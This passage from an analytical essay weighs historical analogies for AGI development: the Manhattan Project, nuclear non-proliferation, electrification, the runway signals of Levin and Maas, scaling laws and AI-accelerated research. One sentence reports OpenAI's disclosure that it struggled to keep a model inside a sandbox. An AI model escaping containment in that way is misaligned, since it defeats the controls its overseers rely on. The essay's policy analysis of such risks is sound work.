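- **Intelsat:** this commercial model is the closest of the three. But only governments and their chosen telecommunications bodies could take part, and a treaty takes longer than founding a company. Today's AI companies would also rather run their own projects than work as contractors.

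Bostrom concedes that other countries might see an intergovernmental body as more legitimate and might pay less American tax on their share of its profits. He also accepts that China might close its own projects in favor of such a body but not in favor of an American company.

His claim about fairness is less secure. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had any part of it, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is slightly more equal. But these figures describe who owns the shares, and his example gives some shares 1,000 votes each and others only one. If just 1 percent of the shares were of the first kind and the rest of the second, their share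 of the vote would be:

(1 × 1,000) ÷ (1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1) = 91 percent

Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely too. Still, a company could have millions of shareholders around the world while a handful of people controlled AGI.

The promise not to seize the company would also be hardest to keep when AGI became most valuable. Bostrom recognises this and adds that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so officials might have to work inside the company or partner with it. By then his plan would look much like the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects, except that foreigners could own part of it. The single-company version would not be open or competitive either, since the government would help one developer by holding back the others.

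### Open and iterative are different things

Openness and iteration are separate features, though the early internet had both. Frontier AI is still developed iteratively, but it has lost much of its openness. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, but when OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods. The leading companies also do not openly release their strongest models.

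As a result, millions of users find faults in released models, but only a company's staff and the few outsiders it invites can examine unreleased ones. The Truth on the Market article *Open Models, Closed Minds* (July 2026) discussed OpenAI's disclosure that it had struggled to keep one of its models inside a sandbox, an environment meant to prevent outside access, which is a fault ordinary users could not have caught by trying out a product.

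Open-weight models restore some of the openness. The same article suggests that the Chinese model Kimi K3 may trail the best closed models by "quarters rather than years". Outsiders can study and adapt such a model, though its developer may keep the training data and methods secret. The case for wide access depends heavily on these releases, which companies could stop at any time. A government that wants the benefits of openness may therefore have to fund open research, as the United States did with ARPANET.

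### Whether AI is spreading like electricity

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts fourteen years from breakthrough to first usable product for electricity, but six for both computers and AI. It concludes that AI has spread at work quickly but "not without precedent". The result depends on which events one counts as the breakthrough and the first usable product. For AI, the paper chooses GPT-2, a 2019 language model that few people outside research used, as the first usable product. If one chose ChatGPT instead, the gap after the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition would be ten years. For electricity, the paper uses the Niagara line, but the Pearl Street power station had paying customers long before that, in 1882.

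It is more useful to ask whether the things that delayed electricity also delay AI.

| What slowed electricity | Does it slow AI? |
|---|---|
| Power lines had not reached many users | Rarely, because most users already have computers and internet access, though companies still need to build data centres |
| Motors, wiring and new buildings cost a lot up front | Less, because a firm can rent a model by the month |
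| Owners had to reorganise production | Yes, especially in large organisations |
| Managers had to learn what the technology could do | Yes, but the models can help teach them |
| Law and professional rules | Probably more than they slowed electric motors, in fields such as medicine |

The North Carolina study found that finance and infrastructure mattered, and AI users mostly avoid these obstacles. Electricity's forty-year delay is therefore probably too long a forecast for AI. Reorganisation and law could still hold up the largest gains for years.

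The evidence on adoption so far fits more than one account. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a rise in private investment in American AI from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, and a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic's report on uneven AI adoption (2025) cites a Gallup finding that AI use at work had nearly doubled in two years. But Thompson, writing in May 2026, found that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. In November, Vinsel told a conference of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Weak effects on the whole economy could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or they could be the low part of a "J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before their productivity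 rises.

The comparison fits AI research much less well, because AI companies can use their models to help build the next ones. They also face few of the obstacles in the table, since they can change their own working methods without approval from a hospital or regulator. In his July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He still defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He does not expect any such milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. But a company could have a very powerful model long before most offices had learned to use the previous one, and a government worried about cyberattacks or weapons would have to respond to the model in the laboratory.

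## The view that these comparisons mislead

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear weapons appear to have become the dominant comparison. Critics who think historical analogies mislead people about AI therefore write mostly about the bomb. Some think that people who invoke the Manhattan Project misremember it. Others accept their account of it but think AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that should change policy.

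### What a new Manhattan Project would copy

In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) complained that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, whether for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity or nutritional supplements. In Google's collection of scanned books, such phrases were rare during the Cold War and began to spread only after the Soviet Union fell. Wellerstein thinks people use them to mean little more than a big government investment. Anyone who meant the comparison seriously would have to accept the project's secrecy, which he says affected everything else about it.

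Nobody publicly called for the original Manhattan Project. Einstein and Szilard lobbied President Roosevelt in private, and once work began, security officers would have silenced anyone who campaigned for it. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy. Bush guessed then that the bomb would cost $400 million, a fifth of what the government eventually spent. When members of Congress asked what was using so many scarce resources, officials sent them away. One of them, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House.

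The project's purpose also changed with little debate. It began as a deterrent against a German bomb, but Germany never mounted a full production effort. Officials came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of this change, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy. A committee on postwar questions began work only in May 1945, and the United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy. Wellerstein adds that later policies rested on the mistaken beliefs that there was a single atomic "secret" and that the American monopoly would last.

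An AGI project organised this way would postpone the hardest questions, such as who may use the system and against whom. Aschenbrenner's version avoids part of the problem, since he wants Congress to be informed and the Senate to confirm the project's leaders. But the public could not easily debate the purpose of a project whose progress was secret, and that purpose might change, as the Manhattan Project's did in 1945.

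Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only in response to an existential threat comparable to the feared Nazi bomb. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises could reply that superintelligence in Chinese hands would be such a threat, but they would have to prove it. Wellerstein's standard may also be too easy to meet, because the original project met it even though the fear of a Nazi bomb turned out to be mistaken. A government that overestimated Chinese progress could justify a secret AGI project in the same way.

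Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a possible alternative, especially for work that combines government laboratories, universities and companies, though he notes that it has critics too. He is wary of nostalgia for Apollo, a program that many Americans at the time considered extravagant Cold War propaganda.

### Why AI is harder to control than uranium

Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations criticise a different part of the comparison. Their article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is about proposals to control AI the way governments have controlled nuclear technology since 1945. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)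 as an example for AI governance.

Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel. Its members let some countries have nuclear material for power stations and deny it to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, which for nuclear technology is plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which depends on TSMC, ASML and the American designer Nvidia. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips, and anyone can copy a finished model. Kahn and Horowitz conclude that export controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

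Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they are more hopeful about chip controls. The one fortunate similarity they see is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and they note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They think governments could limit who trains the most advanced models but could do almost nothing to stop a model from spreading once its developer had released it. The two articles agree that chip controls can delay a rival, but they disagree about how long the delay lasts and whether it is worth the trouble.

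The need to tell civilian from military uses is a more serious obstacle. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors have specific activities to look for. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI models have no such division between uses, since the same system could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Inspectors from an "IAEA for AI" could count chips, but they could not learn from the count what anyone was using them for.

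Kahn and Horowitz also argue that nuclear weapons are unusual because even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. This helps explain why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers or engines, rises gradually with performance. If so, a country that is slightly behind is only at a slight disadvantage, and preventing it from having any AI makes little sense. They concede that superintelligence could change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI usually do so because they take that possibility seriously, so this part of the argument will persuade only readers who already doubt that superintelligence would bring a lasting lead.

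Kahn and Horowitz respond to the worry that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction by arguing that physics graduates could also help, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. This comparison understates the problem because training a physicist takes years, and a physicist can refuse to help, whereas a company or a thief can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

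They recommend upgrading bodies that already set rules for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero look to agreements on behaviour, such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but limited how close together they operated. These are also historical comparisons, and they need the same check on causes and differences as the nuclear one. One difference is that aviation regulators can ground a faulty aircraft, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

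### Who decides and who pays

Rebecca Gibbons thinks writers have neglected three parts of the nuclear comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. On command and control, she compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, to the head of an AI company, who can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements worry the public and politicians. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to take part in the decision.

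Releasing an AI model resembles launching a nuclear weapon only up to the decision itself. A launch would kill people within about half an hour, while a released model does its harm later and indirectly, when other people use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to giving the public a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. A rule requiring two people to approve a launch works because they know roughly what the weapon will do. Two people approving a model's release would still have to guess how millions of strangers might use it, so an AI company would need tests and outside review as well as a second signature. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time and space to prepare for the threats from advanced AI.

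The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the decisive difference between AI today and the Manhattan Project is political economy, meaning who owns the work, who finances it and who profits from it (Tooze 2026, *Against historic normalization*). The wartime physicists wrestled with their consciences on a government budget, while AI, he writes, runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He made the case in a *Financial Times* column on 2 October 2026 and discussed it in his newsletter the next day.

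Private investment makes AI development harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Roosevelt could have ended it with an order, and DuPont, which was working for a one-dollar fee, would have lost almost nothing. A government that halted frontier AI today would hurt shareholders, lenders and anyone whose pension depends on technology stocks, all of whom would have reason to object. Esteban Actis, whom Tooze cites, predicts that halting the boom would bring down the American economy, which leaves nobody with an incentive to slow down. That prediction is too strong, because governments have accepted large economic losses in wars and in the pandemic, and a safety rule for the most dangerous models need not stop the whole boom. Still, anyone who proposes to merge or pause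 the AI labs has to explain what would happen to the investors.

Tooze also distrusts historical analogies in general because he thinks they comfort people. People who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story whose ending they already know. Fascism lost, and the superpowers survived the nuclear arms race. People also speak of the Manhattan Project more readily than of Hiroshima. He fears that such stories hide how new the present situation is. The criticism fits officials who use the project as a slogan for American success. It doesn't fit people who worry about AI and cite Szilard's warnings and the failure of the Baruch Plan, since neither story is comforting.

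Even the financing is less new than Tooze suggests. Private investors paid for much of the British railway boom of the 1840s and for American electrification, and both ended in large losses. Samuel Insull's heavily indebted group of electricity companies collapsed in 1932, but the power stations kept running under other owners. Tooze's objection is therefore strongest against comparisons with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN, which taxpayers funded, and weaker against the comparison with electricity.

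### Why a poor comparison can last

Officials may keep using a comparison after critics have found its flaws. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how American leaders reasoned when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He examined whether they used historical precedents only to justify a policy they had already chosen. He concluded that the precedents also shaped their thinking, and that three of them could account for the choices they made.

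American leaders deciding what to do in Vietnam took the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler as a lesson not to appease an aggressor. They took the Korean War as a sign that the United States could save a threatened ally if it escalated gradually. They gave less weight to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, a warning that a Western army could lose in Vietnam itself. A reader's chapter notes on *Analogies at War* list six ways leaders use an analogy in such decisions, including to judge the stakes, the moral questions, the options and the risks. A leader who accepts one comparison may therefore settle several questions at once without examining each.

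Khong draws on psychology to explain why leaders use historical analogies badly. He argues that they pick a precedent "on the basis of superficial similarities" and favour events that come easily to mind. They then tend to fit new evidence into the precedent and overlook evidence against it. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong's passage on superficial similarities and applies it to the Obama administration's use of Vietnam in thinking about Afghanistan.

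The Manhattan Project and AI development both involve brilliant scientists, a rival great power and inventors who fear their own invention. If Khong is right, these surface similarities could attract officials to the comparison whether or not AI has a narrow objective or a scarce input like uranium. But his evidence comes from one set of decisions about war, made by people who remembered Munich and Korea. Today's officials know the Manhattan Project from books and films, and may be less attached to the comparison.

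Leaders also have a political reason to keep using an analogy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three studies with 4,444 participants, which found that appeals to historical analogies increased Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. An adviser who shows that a comparison is weak may therefore be asking a president to give up a useful way to build public confidence.

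One remedy is to consider more comparisons. Matthijs Maas collected 55 for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for or what side effects it has. They include AI as a brain, an alien, a tool, a slave, a judge and a pollutant. The entry on AI as a critical strategic asset uses nuclear weapons as an example. The blog Making Science Public (2025) reports dozens of newer papers on AI metaphors.

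Maas traces the influence of metaphors from research funding to court rulings. In the early 1950s, for example, Soviet ideologues attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and research moved from building machines that think towards managing large systems. In the courts, artists suing the makers of image generators have called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders have compared a model to an inspector who only measures the art, which would make copyright claims much harder to win. Proposals for an IAEA or a CERN for AI also bring in assumptions about which problems need an international body and whether governments could create one.

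The effect can be modest. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, most people favoured police and punishment whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", though the "beast" group favoured them more. Maas does not want people to stop using analogies, and holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for a metaphor that only directs attention, but a prediction that AGI will take three years because the atomic bomb did can be false.

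### How far Hatz's reply reaches

Hatz's review of 43 works is the fullest answer to these critics. She searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, the research paper repository arXiv, and the wider web for "artificial intelligence" combined with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". After reading the titles, abstracts and introductions, she kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, then added others from their reference lists. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and those that made no recommendations for AI.

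These rules suit a summary of lessons, but they favour authors who had already found nuclear history useful. They would have excluded a critic who rejected the comparison and recommended nothing. The review shows what researchers do with the nuclear comparison, but Hatz does not count how many of the 43 works use it for each purpose, and the review cannot show how often the comparison misleads people.

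Hatz finds three uses for the nuclear analogy that do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. The first is to supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate through superintelligence would expect its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

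Borrowed concepts still carry assumptions. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side knowing that the other could strike back. The AI version works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it, and a government that adopted the concept without checking this could feel safer than it was. AI may not need to resemble nuclear weapons closely in general for the concept to apply, but it does need to resemble them in the respects the theory depends on.

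The second purpose is to warn, and Hatz considers it useful to find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Researchers studying the IAEA, for instance, have pointed out that it has struggled to enforce its rules even for nuclear material. Kahn and Horowitz could agree with that. Their complaint is that work on an IAEA for AI takes time away from better ideas, and a careful study of why it would fail could help end that work sooner.

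The third use of history is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people proposed that nations hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt, and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report set out a plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for AI. This use requires the least similarity between past and present, because it shows only that governments once considered such a step. But it doesn't help people choose between bold proposals, because someone who wants a secret national project can cite the 1940s as easily as someone who wants an international monopoly.

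Hatz acknowledges that these purposes require less similarity than copying a policy directly would. Her defence therefore gives little support to people who want to copy the Manhattan Project, the IAEA or CERN. They still have to show that the conditions that made the original succeed are also present in AI.

The studies of nuclear power stations that Hatz reviewed come closer to meeting that demand. Like AI companies, the operators are often private businesses running complicated technology that could harm outsiders. Researchers have drawn on nuclear regulation for rules requiring developers to show their systems are safe before using them, for reporting accidents and near misses, and for insurance against disasters. Hatz finds these studies quite optimistic, although they usually recommend changes to fit AI. Regulators can inspect a reactor against known physical limits, but there is no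 agreed way yet to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

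## Whether the goal is clear and the science is ready

A government could copy the Manhattan Project's budget, secrecy and chain of command and still fail to build AGI if nobody yet knew how. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when that had changed. They accepted that AI in 2020 was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project, but saw no reason why it should stay that way.

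### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for the stage at which a crash programme could finish the job. By then researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining questions are clear enough for engineers to work on. A government that saw a runway might "sprint" down it with a project ten to a hundred times larger than any existing one. Matching the peak effort of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, relative to the size of the economy, would have cost the United States about $80 billion a year in 2020. The aim would be to finish in roughly three and a half to eight years instead of a decade or more. A government could quietly fund companies and spread the work over many sites instead of building a secret town in the desert.

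A sprint's success depends on the problem's surface area, which is how far people can divide it into parts and work on them at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of ideas that each depend on the one before, and hiring thousands more people does little to speed up the work. Once researchers have broken the problem into separate tasks, more money speeds up progress. Levin and Maas place AI on a scale between two extremes. At one extreme, nobody has formulated the problem, as was the case before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. At the other, every scientific question has an answer, and someone only has to build the hardware or supply the data.

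They describe three possibilities:

1. **The runway lies ahead.** AGI needs more basic research before a sprint could work. Levin and Maas thought this most likely.
2. **The field is already on the runway.** Existing methods would produce AGI if someone made the models large enough. In that case a state could overtake OpenAI by spending more, and either no state had noticed or one had secretly begun.
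3. **There is no runway.** AGI arrives through one last discovery that costs almost nothing to apply to existing computers, so a huge budget never becomes useful.

They doubted the third possibility because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics experiments all ended in large-scale engineering. But these are all famous megaprojects, which involve large-scale engineering almost by definition. A list of megaprojects leaves out advances like public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages and came from a few mathematical ideas in the 1970s.

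Whether more money could bring AGI soon matters for diplomacy as well as for budgets. Levin and Maas argue that governments find it easy to support cooperation on AI while they believe that no amount of money would do so. A government that changed its mind would assume that its rivals could also launch a crash program, and might start its own first to avoid losing. It could do this even if it was wrong about the science.

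To reduce the risk of such surprises, they propose six signals that a field is nearing its runway. The bomb project showed most of them by 1942.

| Signal | What to look for | The bomb in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Separate tasks that would together add up to the goal | Separate uranium-235, make plutonium, design a weapon |
| A known relation of inputs to results | Estimates of what more money, data or equipment would achieve | Rough estimates of how much material a bomb needed |
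| Capital intensity | Progress that depends on things money can buy | Most of the cost was factories |
| Parallel approaches | Several ways round each likely obstacle | Several methods of separating uranium, plus the plutonium route |
| Fast feedback | Quick tests of each idea | Quick in the laboratory, slow in the factories |
| Behaviour of key actors | Sudden changes in budgets, secrecy or policy | American physicists had stopped publishing on fission |

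### From 1932 to 1942

Levin and Maas claim that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still have had no bomb by 1935. The history of the physics supports them. A bomb depends on neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter an atom's nucleus easily. But nobody yet knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and nobody identified uranium-235 until 1935. An official with unlimited money could have bought laboratories and particle accelerators, but could not have ordered a plant to separate uranium-235, because no one knew it existed.

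Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one. The following year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons. They almost certainly split some of it, but believed they had made new, heavier elements. More money might have produced more experiments like this one, and perhaps an earlier discovery of fission, but nobody could have predicted when it would come.

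The number of problems that different groups could work on separately grew quickly after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. Within months, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained the result, and teams in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases extra neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Niels Bohr worked out that uranium-235 was the isotope that split most readily. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of it. Their figure was much too low, but it persuaded the British government that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. Chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium in early 1941. By 1942 the Army could therefore give the uranium to one contractor, the plutonium to another and the weapon to a third group.

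### Martin and Halina's five objections

Martin and Halina objected in 2019 that AI lacked all five conditions that made it possible to build the atomic bomb in three years: mature science, a narrow objective, experts working on one goal, state money and fear of an enemy. They argued that nobody understands the principles of intelligence in animals or machines. They doubted that governments could recreate the wartime concentration of experts, since many advocates of AI would be aghast at a plan to confine researchers in a government laboratory. They also thought states rarely spend so much on one project in peacetime. For example, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion.

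Martin and Halina overstate how much of the physics was finished beforehand when they write that the Manhattan Project needed very little new nuclear physics. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission less than four years before the Army set up its engineer district, and Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, more than three months after that. Los Alamos had to redesign the weapon because of the plutonium measurements of 1944. That September, the first large reactor at Hanford shut down soon after starting because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. Adding fuel solved the problem, and DuPont's engineers had left room for it.

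The project could therefore start before the science was complete, as long as there was enough theory to keep any one surprise from upsetting the whole plan. An unfavorable measurement could rule out one bomb design, but by late 1942 it was unlikely to show that no bomb was possible.

This weakens the objection that the science is too immature for a crash programme in AI. Engineers built steam engines for over a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and AI developers may likewise not need a theory of intelligence. But they do need some way to predict what a larger effort would achieve, which the bomb's designers got from theory. Two earlier attempts to build intelligent machines went ahead without any way to make such predictions.

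### Two programmes that started too early

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, which was to last ten years and cost more than $400 million. Its planners wanted computers that could reason, translate languages and converse with people. They based almost everything on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions from them. The researchers built working machines, the largest with 512 processors, but these could not do what the planners had promised. Meanwhile ordinary computers became so fast that few customers wanted special hardware. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

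DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. It spent about $1 billion over ten years. Some of the money went to faster chips and computers, some to general abilities such as vision and speech, and some to military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. It later went faster, but it still had trouble with shadows and changes in the road surface, and DARPA gave up on it before the end of the 1980s. The initiative helped to develop parallel computers, and DARPA increasingly focused on those instead of machine intelligence.

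Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. This exposes a weakness in their first signal, because both programmes had detailed roadmaps. DARPA assumed that enough hand-written rules, running on fast enough machines, would amount to intelligence. The approach that later succeeded was to train large neural networks on huge collections of data. A simple form of it existed in the 1980s, but the computing power and digital text it needed did not, so DARPA could not have bought them in 1985, just as the Army could not have bought uranium-235 in 1932.

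Neither programme was as large as the sprint Levin and Maas have in mind, since Strategic Computing cost about one eight-hundredth as much a year. But a larger budget would mostly have paid more people to write rules. Levin and Maas reply that even if nine sprints out of ten start too early, the tenth would be reason enough to take the possibility seriously. That is sensible for someone preparing for a rival's success, but a government deciding whether to spend $80 billion a year should also consider the nine that start too early.

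### What larger models reveal about the route

Companies now train their leading models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and the training process rewards successful answers.

The first signal, a roadmap of sub-problems, is stronger than it was in 2020 but still incomplete. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI progress comes mostly from training better predictors, and that other techniques harness the intelligence this produces. If he is right, the obvious next step is to improve the predictor, but that is not a list of tasks whose completion would yield AGI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sees the remaining gaps in specialist know-how, data pipelines and experiments, according to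 the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). DARPA's planners were also confident about their list, and nobody has shown that closing the gaps Wang names would be enough.

Researchers know more about the second signal, the relation of inputs to results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. For training computation C, their result was approximately:

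loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11 percent. These scaling laws let a company use the results of small models to estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Each further improvement takes much more computation than the last.

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. He reported them as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that comes next. The OpenAI figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), except for the unreleased model's, which the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The last column converts the figures on the usual assumption that they are natural logarithms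 per token (a word or part of one).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

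*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a trend that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted to 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the range in the last row in about two and a half to four months, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate.

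The newer rate is based on a few models spanning less than a year, so it may not last. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw suggests that OpenAI repeatedly failed to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain a sudden catch-up without implying that the same pace could continue. The philosopher Toby Ord also says the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

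Even a reliable loss curve only partly predicts what a model can do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore treats loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but an incomplete basis for limits on AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Physicists in 1942 could estimate how much uranium would explode, but AI developers who can estimate a model's loss still have to find out what the model can do.

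Levin and Maas also wanted to know how a government should divide its money between hardware, algorithms and data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers a small-scale answer. Patel and Han combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations and tested them on fairly easy questions. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a frontier model, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

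### Buying researchers as well as computers

The capital intensity of AI development is now much clearer than it was in 2020. Levin and Maas reasoned that money could buy computers but could not reliably buy discoveries, because doubling the number of researchers with doctorates does not double the number of advances. AI systems that do research would weaken this distinction, since a company with more computing power could run more of them.

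The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

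Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

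The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same one-time benefit later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist asks why people think they caused Anthropic's.

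If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of this investigation, reasons that progress also depends on computing power for training, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

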